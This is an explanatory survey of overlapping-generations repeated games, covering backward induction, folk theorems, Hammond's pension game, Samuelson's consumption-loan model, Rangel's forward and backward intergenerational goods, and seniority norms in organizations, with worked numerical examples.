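# Overlapping-generations games: cooperation among players who enter, age and leave

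## Why a known last period undoes cooperation

An overlapping-generations game is an endlessly repeated game whose players each take part for a limited number of periods and enter and leave at different times. Economists and political scientists use such games to model groups that outlast their members. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, give the examples of a legislature, a tribe that provides its own defence and a political party. At any moment, each contains newcomers with a long future in the group, people in mid-career and veterans who will soon leave.

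The usual explanation of cooperation among self-interested people is that they will meet again, so anyone who cheats today can expect to be punished later. This threat doesn't deter a member in their last period, because there is no later period in which to punish them. If everyone can foresee what that member will do, cooperation may break down in earlier periods too.

### One round, then three

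The stage game is the one-period game that the players repeat every period. Here it is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff, and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. So two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 2 if both had cooperated.

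If the same two people play exactly three rounds, and both know it, they might try to agree that each will cooperate for as long as the other does. We can check whether the agreement holds by working backward from the last round.

In round three, the players have no future cooperation to protect. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever happened earlier, so both defect and get 1 each. Both players can work this out in round two. Threatening to defect in round three if the other player defects now therefore has no effect, because both will defect in round three anyway. Defecting also earns 1 more in round two, so both defect. The same reasoning applies to round one, since defection is certain in the two rounds that follow. Each player earns 3 over the whole game, while steady cooperation would have earned each of them 6.

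This reasoning from the last round to the first is called backward induction, and it works for a game of any fixed length. Over a hundred rounds, the players get 100 each instead of the 200 they would get by cooperating.

The argument uses subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by departing after any history of play, including histories that would never occur if everyone followed their strategies. This rules out bluffs, because a threat counts only if the player making it would want to carry it out when the time came.

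The argument also depends on the one-shot prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium. If a stage game had both a good and a bad equilibrium, players could promise each other the good one in the final round as a reward for earlier conduct. The promise would be credible because no one has a reason to deviate from either equilibrium. Benoît and Krishna (1998) generalize this observation in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*. They divide any repeated game into a stretch of ordinary play and an "end-game", and show that cooperation can survive in the first part if the end-game leaves players enough to threaten each other with, which the end-game of the three-round prisoner's dilemma does not.

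Real players do not behave quite as backward induction predicts. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, describes the usual laboratory pattern in games of known length, where subjects cooperate for much of the game and then stop towards the end. Cooperation collapses earlier among subjects who have already played a similar game, so people seem to learn the backward-induction argument, though slowly and incompletely. One explanation is that players are rational but slightly unsure of each other. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, discuss models in which each player gives a small probability to the other being "irrational", meaning someone for whom an apparently foolish action, such as cooperating to the end, is the best one. A perfectly selfish player then has a reason to maintain a reputation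 for being irrational in this way, at least until the end is near. Backward induction therefore predicts behaviour poorly in the first of a hundred rounds but much better in the last few, which are the rounds that matter in an overlapping-generations game because some player is always about to leave.

### Permanent players without a last round

Suppose instead that the same two players play forever. They value later payoffs somewhat less than present ones, as measured by the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 is worth δ now if it comes next period, δ² if it comes the period after that, and so on.

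Let both use grim trigger, which means cooperating as long as everyone always has and never again after any defection. A player who keeps to it earns 2 in every period, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 3 once and then 1 in every later period, worth 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the plan is at least as good when

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

With δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 20 and defecting 12. With δ = 0.4, the values are about 3.3 and 3.7, so cooperation fails. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once both players expect it, neither can do better than defect. Fudenberg and Maskin use a prisoner's dilemma with the same threshold, δ = 1/2, to show how abruptly the set of equilibria changes. Defection in every period is the only equilibrium until δ reaches 1/2, when many others appear.

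Steady cooperation is only one of them. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player if he or she responds as well as possible. In this prisoner's dilemma it is 1, since a player facing a constant defector can always defect in return. In the version of the folk theorem that Fudenberg and Maskin proved for subgame perfect equilibrium, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each of them more than the minmax payoff. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew it long before anyone published it. With three or more players it needs an extra condition, which makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment without also rewarding the player being punished. The outcomes need not be fair. If A always cooperates while B defects every fourth round, A averages 1.5 and B 2.25. Both figures exceed 1,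 so patient players can sustain that arrangement. Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, and the theorem gives no reason to expect good outcomes rather than bad ones.

Benoît and Krishna argue that an infinite future is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation. Cooperation depends on whether, at each moment, a player who is tempted to defect still has enough to lose. Games with several stage-game equilibria can support cooperation over a finite number of rounds, as above, and an endless game can fail to support any. In their example of an endless game, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per period and mutual defection gives 0, while the discount factor starts near 1 and sinks towards 1/2. Far into the game, losing 2 in every future period is equivalent to losing only about 2 today (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). If a lone defector gets 4, defecting gains 2 and cooperation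 can survive. If a lone defector gets 5, the gain is 3, and permanent defection is the only equilibrium even though the game never ends.

### When players leave at different dates

An overlapping-generations game tests this, because every player reaches a period after which they have no future in the game. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (Kim and Morooka, 2024) sets out the standard timetable. The game has n roles, and each role passes from one holder to the next. Each player stays for L periods, called the lifespan, and one player is replaced every T periods, called the overlap. Replacements rotate through the roles, so L = nT. The d-th holder of role i enters at the start of period (d − 1)L + (i − 1)T + 1.

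With two roles and an overlap of two periods, each player stays for four periods. Role A changes hands after periods 4 and 8, and role B after periods 2, 6 and 10. B0, a founding member, is already halfway through a four-period stay when the game begins.

| Periods | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role A** | A1, young | A1, old | A2, young | A2, old | A3, young |
| **Role B** | B0, old | B1, young | B1, old | B2, young | B2, old |

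A1 will certainly defect in period 4, its last. Dickson and Shepsle point out that, in general, a norm that requires people to contribute up to and including their final period cannot be an equilibrium. But B1, who plays with A1 in period 4, has two periods left after that and will spend them with a new player.

Under one possible rule, everyone cooperates except in their own last period, when they may defect and their partner still cooperates. If anyone breaks the rule, everybody defects from then on, including newcomers. Over four periods, a player who follows the rule earns 2, then 0 when an older partner defects in that partner's last period, then 2, then 3 by defecting in their own last period. The total is 7, compared with 4 in a community where nobody ever cooperates.

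Without discounting, no one gains by breaking the rule. A newcomer who defects at once gets 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6 instead of 7. A player who refuses to cooperate with the departing partner in the second period gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 instead of 0 + 2 + 3 = 5. One who defects in the third period gets 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2 + 3 = 5. In the fourth period, the rule allows defection. Because breaking the rule leaves a player strictly worse off in each of the first three periods, the rule also works for players who discount the future slightly.

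Much depends on the young partner cooperating in that second period even though the old partner defects. Suppose B1 defected too, which seems sensible. A1 would then get 1 in period 4 whatever happened in period 3, so A1 would have no reason to cooperate in period 3, and cooperation would unravel again. The final payoff of 3 gives A1 a reason to cooperate in period 3 because B1 can withhold it. B1 is willing to provide it because A2, who has not yet arrived, will treat B1 well or badly depending on what B1 did. Every member has a last period, but new members keep arriving, so there is always somebody present who can still gain or lose.

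The example assumes that newcomers know what happened before they entered. A2 enters in period 5 and has to know what B1 did in period 4.

### Common, staggered and random endings

People often run together several different situations under the heading of "finite lives", and the theory gives them different answers.

If everyone stops at the same commonly known date, backward induction applies in full, even with staggered entry. Suppose everyone knew that the community in the timetable would dissolve after period 10. B2 and A3 would defect in period 10, and therefore also in period 9. By the same reasoning, A2, B1 and A1 would defect in the earlier periods, back to the first, even though they would leave long before the dissolution.

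If exits are staggered and the community continues, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when everyone knows each person's last date, as the rule above shows. This is the overlapping-generations case.

If the end is random, nobody knowingly plays a last round. Benoît and Krishna note that δ can stand for the probability that the game continues to the next period, rather than for impatience. The grim trigger calculation stays the same. A game that continues each time with probability 0.9 lasts ten rounds on average and easily supports cooperation. A game of exactly ten rounds between the same two people supports none, because both players can identify the final round beforehand.

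Salmi examines a case between the known end date and the random one. Each of two partners privately learns their own exit date, and the partnership ends when the first of them leaves, so each knows a date by which the game must be over. Yet if the two dates are independent, a simple trigger strategy sustains cooperation up to the last period. A partner who is leaving tomorrow believes that the other probably isn't and still expects cooperation to continue. Cooperating today keeps the other partner cooperating tomorrow, when the one who is leaving will take advantage of it. With the payoffs used here, this works if the chance that both partners are still there next period is at least 1/2, the same condition as for partners who know nothing about their exit dates.

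Correlation between the dates makes cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose that with some probability the two dates coincide, and that otherwise they are independent. The simple trigger strategy then works only if that probability is below 1/3, because a player in the second-to-last period begins to suspect that the other is in the same position. Salmi constructs a more elaborate equilibrium, in which players start to randomise as their own date approaches, and shows that it sustains long cooperation unless the dates are certain to coincide, provided the partnership is likely to last long enough. So cooperation breaks down when both players know the end date and know that the other knows it. Salmi suggests that an organization facing a reorganization may do better to tell its employees privately than to announce it to everyone. This suggestion rests on what can be an equilibrium, and the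 strategies are intricate enough that one may doubt whether colleagues would arrive at them.

### Where the subject came from

Samuelson (1958) introduced the overlapping structure to economics in *An exact consumption-loan model of interest*. He asked how people who can no longer work can live off those who can, when today's young will never trade with today's old again. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, asked whether such giving needs altruism or could be a form of cooperative egoism. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, considered firms and other long-lived organizations, and asked whether belonging to one with no end date changes what its short-lived members are willing to do.

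The general theory followed within a few years. Three papers examined how much of the ordinary folk theorem still holds when every player eventually retires: Salant's *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players* (1991), Kandori's *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players* (1992), and Smith's *Folk theorems in overlapping generations games* (1992).

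## Transfers from each generation to the one before it

In the simplest overlapping-generations games, the only decision is whether people of working age will support people too old to work. Samuelson posed the problem for an economy in which "nothing will keep at all" (quoted in Cigno, *The Political Economy of Intergenerational Cooperation*, 2005), so nobody can store food for old age or build a house to sell later. Working people produce more than they need and retired people produce nothing, so a person living alone would die soon after he stopped working.

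Lending doesn't solve the problem. Suppose people live for two periods, first young and then old. A young person has food to spare and would like to lend some and be repaid in old age. The old would gladly borrow, but they will be dead when the loan falls due. The next generation could repay it, but they have not been born yet.

Lee (2019), in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*, describes Samuelson's own version, which had two working ages and one retired age. Older workers can lend to young workers because both will be alive in the next period, but this works badly. Older workers need the repayment so much in retirement that they accept an interest rate of about minus 70 per cent over twenty years. If a worker earns 1 in each working period, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, people consume 1.43 when young,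 0.43 when older and 0.13 in retirement. An equal split would give everyone 0.67 at every age.

### What a transfer can achieve

Suppose each person lives for two periods, with an income of 10 when young and 0 when old, and utility in each period is the square root of consumption. If nobody gives anything, each person's lifetime utility is √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16. If every young person gives 5 to an old person, it rises to √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. The people who are already old when the scheme starts gain too, since they receive 5 without having given anything.

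Everyone therefore gains from the gifts, so the outcome without them is not Pareto efficient, meaning that a change could help someone without hurting anyone else. Weil (2008), in *Overlapping Generations*, attributes much of the model's popularity to this inefficiency, because a standard theorem leads economists to expect competitive markets without distortions to be efficient.

Population growth makes the scheme more attractive. If each generation were 20 per cent larger than the one before, a player who gave 5 when young would receive 6 when old. Samuelson called this return, which equals the population growth rate, the biological interest rate.

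Samuelson suggested two "social contrivances" that could bring the transfers about. One is a social contract under which the young support the old and can count on the same support later. The other is money. Suppose each old person holds a token with no use of its own and sells it to a young person for 5 units of food. The young person accepts because the next generation will buy the token. Lee finds money an unappealing interpretation of Samuelson's result, but the two contrivances are closely related. *Money Is Memory* (Dentler, 2026) explains the economist Narayana Kocherlakota's argument that money is a way of keeping records. The token is evidence that its holder once gave food to somebody. With a perfect record of all past gifts, people could achieve anything they can achieve with money.

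Both contrivances depend on what people expect later generations to do. The Economist (2017) retells the model as a story about an island and calls the solution an intergenerational Ponzi scheme. If the islanders knew that one generation would be the last, the scheme would unravel by backward induction, because that generation would have nobody to support it in old age. Even without a last generation, it is unclear why a young person would honour the contract, since the old have nothing to offer in return and the later generation that might return the favour has not agreed to do so.

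### The pension game

Hammond argued that self-interest could be enough to sustain these transfers. In his pension game, a line of players each choose once whether to support their predecessor. *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) uses the following payoffs for the player making the choice.

| | Successor gives | Successor keeps |
|---|---|---|
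| **Player gives** | 50 | 15 |
| **Player keeps** | 70 | 30 |

The first player makes no choice and gets 50 or 30, depending on what the second does. For everyone else, the table looks like a prisoner's dilemma, since keeping gives a higher payoff whatever the successor does. But the successor chooses later and can base that choice on what earlier players did.

Under grim trigger, each player gives if all earlier players gave and keeps otherwise. We can check this strategy after every type of history.

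If everyone so far has given, or nobody has had to choose yet, a player who gives will receive support from the successor and get 50. A player who keeps will receive no support and get 30, so giving is better by 20.

Once any player has kept, the current player's successor will keep no matter what the current player does. Giving then yields 15 and keeping yields 30, so keeping is better. This holds however long ago the defection happened, and even if some players have given since. The threat is therefore credible, and universal giving is a subgame perfect equilibrium.

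This calculation does not require a minimum value of δ, unlike the grim trigger calculation for permanent players, because each player faces a single exchange and the payoffs of 50 and 30 already reflect how much the player values support in old age.

Tit-for-tat, which here means treating one's predecessor as the predecessor treated the player before them, doesn't work in the same way. Offerman and colleagues point out that a player whose predecessor kept is supposed to keep too and get 30, but would get 50 by giving, because the successor would then give in return. Nobody would want to carry out the punishment, so it cannot deter anyone who thinks ahead.

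Grim trigger avoids this problem, but it punishes every later generation for one person's offence. Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, studies strategies that punish only the offender. In the pension game, the offender's successor keeps, and the player after that gives again. The offender gets 30 and the successor gets 70. If the successor gives instead, by mistake or out of kindness, the next player treats this as a new offence and keeps, so the successor gets 15. Rangel proved that in his model these strategies can sustain every path of transfers that any subgame perfect equilibrium can sustain, including equilibria that use grim trigger.

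Both rules assume that no generation is known to be the last, but giving can still be worthwhile when the end is uncertain. Suppose that another player follows with probability p, and that the last player receives nothing. Under grim trigger, giving is worth 50p + 15(1 − p) and keeping is worth 30, so giving is at least as good when p ≥ 3/7, or about 0.43.

The rules also require players to know the full past. Under grim trigger, a player must know whether anyone has ever kept. The milder rule needs a long record too, because a player who sees that the predecessor kept must work out whether this was an offence or a punishment for one. Rangel cites a result by Bhaskar that players stop giving if they see only a fixed number of recent choices and do not randomise.

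### Declaring the past void

Nobody giving is also an equilibrium, because a player who expects the successor to keep regardless gets 15 by giving and 30 by keeping. According to Offerman and colleagues, Hammond thought it reasonable to expect people to coordinate on the better equilibrium, since all of them would prefer it. That assumption concerns psychology as well as logic, and most of the students in Offerman and colleagues' experiment chose to keep.

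A deeper difficulty with Hammond's suggestion is that players can gain by abandoning the punishment. Suppose that someone has kept, and every later player is now supposed to keep as well. The next player could propose to the successor that they ignore the past and restart the scheme, with the proposer as its first recipient. The successor would gain by agreeing, because giving under a new scheme yields 50 and continuing the punishment yields 30. The proposer would get 70.

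If players can agree to restart after an offence, they can agree to restart at any time. A player whose predecessors all gave can keep instead of giving, call for a restart and hope to get 70 instead of 50. If everyone expects successors to accept such calls, nobody has a reason to give. The ability to coordinate on the better equilibrium was supposed to get the scheme started, but it also removes the punishment that sustains it.

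Economists have responded by accepting only equilibria that nobody would want to restart. Kocherlakota (1996) introduced one such restriction in *Reconsideration-proofness*, and Bassetto, Huo and Ríos-Rull (2018) explain it in *Organizational Equilibrium with Capital*. The player whose turn it is must expect the same payoff after every possible history. If some histories led to lower payoffs than others, after the worse ones players would want to act as though something else had happened. Among the equilibria that meet this requirement, Kocherlakota selects those with the highest payoff.

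Grim trigger in the pension game fails this test, because a player expects 50 after a clean history and 30 after an offence. If players do not randomise, only "nobody gives" passes. If everyone gave after every history, each player would get 50, but any player could then get 70 by not giving, without being punished.

The prospects for transfers are better if people can choose how much to give. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2005) developed an equilibrium for overlapping generations that, as Bassetto and colleagues describe it, also requires that no generation gain by giving nothing and leaving the next one to start the scheme. Starting with a gift of 5 in the square-root example would fail this condition, because a young person could keep all 10, wait for the next generation to begin, and get √10 + √5 = 5.40 instead of 4.47.

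The solution is to start with a small gift of 1.72. Later gifts are 2.54, 3.03, 3.36, 3.59 and so on, rising more and more slowly towards 5. Each generation receives just enough more than it gives to have a lifetime utility of 4.47. For example, the first givers get √(10 − 1.72) + √2.54 = 4.47. If anyone departs from the sequence, the next generation starts again at 1.72. Someone who gives nothing therefore gains nothing, because they get √10 + √1.72, which is also 4.47. A slightly smaller first gift would make giving nothing strictly worse than following the sequence.

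All the givers do as well as they would have with gifts of 5 from the beginning. The people who were already old when the scheme started do worse, because they receive 1.72 instead of 5. Kocherlakota's condition alone would allow gifts of 5 immediately, provided that a departure from 5 sent people back to the gradual sequence. The condition about waiting rules this out, because a society that could agree on 5 today could presumably agree on it again tomorrow. Bassetto and colleagues find a similar pattern in models with capital, where governments and savers build up goodwill gradually.

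Rangel does not impose these restrictions and keeps the whole set of equilibria, arguing that game theorists have not yet found a fully satisfactory justification for narrowing it. A restart requires successors to believe the person proposing it, and they might reasonably doubt that the next generation would respect a scheme whose founder had just broken the previous one. Still, an arrangement that survives only because nobody thinks of restarting it looks fragile, and the square-root example shows that people can avoid this weakness without giving up much.

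### Contracts that the old sell to the young

In *Laws as Assets*, Kotlikoff, Persson and Svensson (1986) describe a social contract that one generation owns and sells to the next. They designed it to address a problem in taxation. A government promises low taxes on capital to encourage people to save. Once they have saved, the government is tempted to break its promise, because a heavy tax can no longer discourage saving that has already happened. People who foresee this save too little.

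In *Social Contracts as Assets*, the version published in 1988, the contract specifies low capital taxes, and each young generation buys it from the old with a transfer. In Rangel's summary of the model, every generation elects its own government and receives a large payment in old age only if it kept its capital taxes low. A generation that broke the contract would make it worthless and so have nothing to sell.

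The buyers must also prefer the existing contract to a new one, which is the restart problem again. Kotlikoff and colleagues construct the contract so that the benefit of buying it exceeds both its price and the gain from setting up another. This limits what the old can charge, because if they ask for too much, the young will do better to refuse and set up their own.

In the pension game, a generation earns support in old age by having supported its own parents. Kotlikoff and colleagues make that support also depend on how the generation treated its own members. The next generation can then enforce other promises by withholding support from a generation that broke them.

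### Goods for people not yet born

Samuelson left children out of his model. Cigno observes that children need support even more than the old do, since they haven't had a working life in which to save, and that they cannot sign a contract to repay their parents. People who don't yet exist likewise cannot agree to pay for clean air or basic research that may benefit them.

Rangel calls spending that benefits later generations a forward intergenerational good, and support for the old a backward one. In his basic model, people live for three periods, and the middle-aged decide how much of each good to pay for. If they can choose only forward goods, selfish people pay for none, because they can't lose the benefits of what earlier generations did and they gain nothing from what later generations will do.

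The answer is to link the two decisions by supporting people in old age only if they both supported their parents and invested enough in their successors. Selfish people will comply if the whole arrangement leaves them no worse off than if they gave and received nothing.

In the square-root example, suppose that the young give b to the old and invest f in something that benefits only later generations. They are willing to do so when

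√(10 − b − f) + √b ≥ √10.

With b = 5, they will invest up to 4.14. The largest investment that any transfer can support is 5, when b = 2.5. People then consume 2.5 in each period and get a payoff of 3.16, the same as without cooperation.

This condition does not depend on how much later generations benefit. An investment that costs 4 can be part of an equilibrium even if it does little good, but one that costs 6 cannot, however much it would help everyone born afterwards. Rangel shows that risk and delay make no difference either, as long as the people paying receive none of the benefits. If they receive some, they will pay for part of the investment out of self-interest, but still too little unless the investment affects their support in old age.

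A guarantee for the old can therefore harm the young. If the law requires every young person to give at least 1, someone who gives only that and invests nothing gets √9 + √1 = 4, so successors have less to withhold. The largest forward investment people will make then falls from 5 to 2. With a guaranteed transfer of 5, it falls to zero, because the old receive the best possible transfer however little they invested. In Rangel's model, requiring a minimum level of forward investment doesn't have this drawback and raises the total that people can sustain. He also suggests a constitutional rule that ties spending on future generations to each dollar spent on the old.

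Rangel thinks it plausible that people make this link in families, where parents may realise that how they treat their children will affect how their children treat them. He sees little sign of it in politics, where voters don't seem to connect pensions with environmental policy. His result therefore shows how pensions could help to pay for a better environment, but doesn't establish that they do.

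### Voters and public pensions

In a public pension system, a majority of voters decides whether payments continue. Rangel describes several models, including those of Hansson and Stuart (1989) and Cooley and Soares (1999), that extend Hammond's reasoning to this case. People who live for many periods care about the taxes they have yet to pay and the pensions they have yet to receive. They ignore their past contributions because voting against the system would not recover them.

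Rangel's version divides life into nine decades, with two spent as a child, five as a worker and two in retirement. If each worker pays a tax of 1, each retired person gets 2.5. If interest is 50 per cent a decade, or about 4 per cent a year, workers in their sixth decade have two payments left, with a present value of 1.67, and expect pensions with a present value of 1.85, so they want the system to continue. Workers in their fifth decade expect to pay 2.11 and receive only 1.23, so they would rather end it.

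The seven adult age groups are of equal size, and pensions survive because the four oldest vote for them. Workers in their fifties and sixties vote in favour because they believe that, if pensions stopped now, the next electorate would not restore them in time. This belief plays the same role as the successor's threat in the pension game, but it depends on the election result because nobody can see individual votes. Rangel cites calculations by Bohn (1998) suggesting that Social Security in the United States had a positive future value for voters at or above the median age and a negative one for the young.

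If pensions are linked to environmental spending, the oldest group opposes the spending because its members will not be alive to lose a future pension. Only three of the seven groups are in favour, so the proposal fails. But if people in their sixth decade or older were twice as likely to vote as younger adults, those three groups would cast six of every eleven votes and could pass the proposal if the tax was small enough. An ageing electorate can therefore be good for future generations, provided that voters link pensions to environmental spending.

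These models assume that every generation has the same income, but one generation may work through a boom and another through a depression, so there is a case for transfers that share the risk. Lancia, Russo and Worrall (2024), in *Intergenerational Insurance*, study such transfers when the young are free to refuse. A young generation that has done well should give more, but it may be better off keeping its income. When full insurance would require more than it is willing to give, the best scheme promises it more in old age, which the next generation has to provide. One generation's good or bad luck therefore affects transfers among people born later, until conditions allow the scheme to reset.

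## Organizations in which the young work and the old are excused

In the pension game, each generation gives something directly to the one before it. Members of a firm or a village more often work towards something they all share, such as a profitable business or protection from raiders. In Cremer's model of such organizations, members of different ages choose how much effort to put in, everyone benefits from the total, and each would rather leave the work to the others. As before, nobody can make members work in their last period.

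The simplest case has one young member and one old member at a time. Working lowers a member's own payoff by 1.5 and adds 1 to the payoff of both, so the worker loses 0.5 overall. The old therefore never work. Suppose the rule is that only the young have to work. A young member loses 0.5 by working, then gets 1 in old age when the next young member works, for a lifetime payoff of 0.5. A young member who shirks gets 0 now and, if shirking ends the arrangement, 0 in old age as well, so the young work.

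Backward induction doesn't unravel this arrangement because members still have something to lose in their last period. They no longer work, but they enjoy what the younger member produces, and they would lose that if they had shirked earlier. The rule has to excuse the old openly, or every retiring member would break it and set off the punishment.

### How many periods members will work

Dickson and Shepsle work out how much effort such a rule can sustain. Each generation has N members who stay for L periods, so the group always has NL members. In every period, each member either contributes or doesn't. A contribution takes c from the contributor's payoff and adds 1 to the payoff of every member, including the contributor. Because c lies between 1 and NL, contributing always lowers the contributor's own payoff in that period but raises the group's total. Members do not discount the future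 and can see who contributed in the past.

Under the rule, members work for their first k periods and then stop. If anyone shirks during those periods, nobody ever works again. While everyone complies, Nk members work in each period, so each member receives Nk, minus c if they are working.

Consider a member with r working periods left, counting the present one. Those periods will bring r(Nk − c), and the excused periods at the end will bring (L − k)Nk. If the member shirks now, the others still contribute this period, which yields Nk − 1, and there is nothing afterwards. The member therefore complies if

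r(Nk − c) + (L − k)Nk ≥ Nk − 1.

This has to hold at every working age, but it is enough to check the age at which shirking is most tempting.

When c is less than Nk, even the members who are working gain in each period. Members have less to look forward to each period, so the temptation to shirk is greatest in the last working period. Setting r = 1 gives (L − k)Nk ≥ c − 1, which always holds here if there is at least one excused period. Dickson and Shepsle credit Cremer with the first proof of this case.

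When c is more than Nk, members lose in every working period and put up with it for the sake of the excused periods to come. The temptation is then greatest for newcomers, who have all the losses ahead of them. Setting r = k gives

k(NL − c) ≥ Nk − 1,

where the left side is a member's payoff over the whole stay.

In a group with one member per generation, where each member lives for five periods and c = 3, members will work for four periods. In the fourth, a member who works gets 4 − 3 = 1 in that period and 4 in the excused fifth period, a total of 5, while one who shirks gets 3. The lifetime payoff is 8. It would be 10 if everyone worked in all five periods, but no one would work in the fifth.

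If c = 4.5, the group can sustain much less.

| Working periods (k) | Newcomer complies | Newcomer shirks | Sustainable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Just |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | No |

Each extra working period in the rule adds only 0.5 to the lifetime payoff of a member who complies, but it adds 1 to what a newcomer can get by shirking immediately. Members would all be better off with four working periods than with two, and with five they would get 2.5, but the best rule they can sustain gives them only 1. A different punishment wouldn't help because, as Dickson and Shepsle point out, no punishment in the model can deter shirking if permanent collapse cannot.

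As c rises, cooperation fails completely soon after it starts to fail. With five members per generation and a lifespan of eleven periods, the group can sustain ten working periods until c reaches 50.1. Above 51 it can sustain none, although contributions would still benefit the group until c reached 55.

### Late starts and sabbaticals

The rule just described produces what Dickson and Shepsle call a seniority equilibrium, in which members contribute up to a certain age and are then excused. In a dependency equilibrium, members do nothing at first, work for an unbroken stretch, and then stop for good. In a sabbatical equilibrium, they take one or more breaks between working periods before stopping for good.

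Dickson and Shepsle prove that for every dependency equilibrium in which the young are idle, there is a seniority equilibrium that gives members a higher payoff over their whole stay. It keeps the same retirement age but has members work from their first period. In the five-period example with c = 3, members get 6 if they work in their second through fourth periods, and 8 if they also work in their first.

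They state in their introduction that seniority also beats sabbaticals, but they prove only the result about dependency. Sabbaticals can do equally well. Suppose c = 4.5 and members work in their first and third periods. A newcomer gets 1 whether they comply or shirk. In the third period, complying is worth 1.5 and shirking 1. The rule is therefore an equilibrium with a lifetime payoff of 1, the same as the best seniority equilibrium.

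Groups may have good reasons to excuse newcomers at first. The calculation assumes that work is equally burdensome at every age, which is often untrue. Dickson and Shepsle give the example of a tribe whose boys mind animals and do household chores until they are strong enough to fight, and whose elders leave the fighting to younger men. A political party may likewise spare its newest legislators while they make their seats safe.

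Sabbaticals require more information than the other patterns because members have to know whether a colleague who isn't working is on leave or shirking. When members stop work only once, at a known age, a ceremony can mark the change. Dickson and Shepsle note that university sabbaticals began because trustees worried about exhausted professors, which suggests that work became harder over years of teaching and easier again after a rest.

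### How members of different ages would vote

A group can often sustain several values of k, and its members may disagree about which to choose because they care only about the periods they have left, like voters deciding on pensions. The table shows the payoff that members of each age can still expect in the five-period group with c = 3.

| Member's current period | If k = 3 | If k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
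| First | 6 | 8 |
| Second | 6 | 7 |
| Third | 6 | 6 |
| Fourth | 6 | 5 |
| Fifth | 3 | 4 |

The youngest want more work because they will benefit from it throughout their stay. The oldest agree because they will enjoy the extra output without producing any of it. Only the member in the fourth period is opposed, since he or she would have to work now instead of resting. The member in the third period is indifferent, so k = 4 wins.

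Opposition grows with the cost of effort, c. Dickson and Shepsle consider a group with five members per generation and a lifespan of eleven periods. Working for ten periods (k = 10) is sustainable at each cost they try. When c = 23, eight of the eleven age groups prefer k = 10, and when c = 33, six do. When c = 43, too many mid-career members would rather stop sooner, and k = 8 defeats every alternative, giving a lifetime payoff of 96 instead of the 120 from k = 10.

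Newcomers choosing a rule for their whole stay would choose ten periods, but a majority of current members chooses eight. That majority would do so again next period because the mix of ages never changes. Dickson and Shepsle suggest that groups which can renegotiate their norms tend to settle on such a majority winner. They treat all votes as equal, though they acknowledge that tribal elders and senior members of Congress often have more influence than their juniors.

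### Giving the hardest tasks to the youngest

Cremer applied his theory to careers and showed that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. To see why, suppose the five-period group has four jobs, one for each working age. Three of them each lower the worker's payoff by 2 and add 1 to everyone's. The fourth lowers the worker's payoff by 8 and adds 2 to everyone's. If all four get done, each member receives 5 per period, before subtracting the loss from their own job.

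If members do the hard job in their fourth period, they get 5 − 8 = −3 then and 5 in retirement, a total of 2. They would get 3 by refusing, so they refuse. If they do the hard job on entry, they can expect 11 over their whole stay, compared with 3 if they refuse. By the fourth period they have only an easy job left, and they get 8 by doing it, compared with 4 by shirking.

Members do the same jobs over their careers whether the hard job comes early or late. Without discounting, a newcomer expects the same total payoff from either order, but doing the hard job early leaves less work for the years when members have few future benefits to lose. *Sustaining Cooperation Through Strategic Self-Interested Actions* (Lancia and Russo, 2018) describes how Shepsle and Nalebuff (1990) adapted Cremer's model to political parties, in which junior members put in the work and the most senior enjoy the perks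 of office.

The argument is about incentives, but ability matters too. An organization may do better with a different order if experienced workers do the hard job much better than newcomers, or if newcomers value the distant future very little.

### When members see only the results

In many organizations, people can see the results but not how hard each person worked, and a bad result may just reflect bad luck. Lancia and Russo study this problem in an organization with one young member and one old member. The old member never cooperates. The young member may work or shirk, and everyone else sees only whether output was high or low.

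Suppose output is low with probability 0.2 if the young member works and 0.6 if he or she shirks. The young member gains 2 by shirking, but would lose 10 in old age if cooperation ended permanently. If low output ends cooperation with probability x, shirking raises the probability that cooperation ends by 0.4x, an expected loss of 4x. The threat deters shirking only if x is at least 1/2.

This threat hurts members because the organization sometimes has to carry it out when nobody has done anything wrong. Even if every young member works, output is low in one period out of five, and cooperation ends in half of those periods. Cooperation therefore lasts ten periods on average, and each young member bears an expected loss of 1.

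Lancia and Russo's solution uses activities that members pursue for their own benefit and that others can observe. Suppose members can take training that also makes their work for the organization easier. If extra training reduces the saving from shirking from 2 to 1, x can fall to 1/4. Cooperation then lasts twenty periods on average, and the expected loss falls to 0.5. The organization should ask members to train more than they would for their own benefit, provided that the extra training lowers their payoff by less than the 0.5 they gain.

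Outside consulting has the opposite effect if it competes with the member's regular work for time and energy, so the organization should ask members to do less of it than they would like. In both cases, anyone who departs from the prescribed amount is certain to lose the next member's cooperation, because there is no doubt about what they did.

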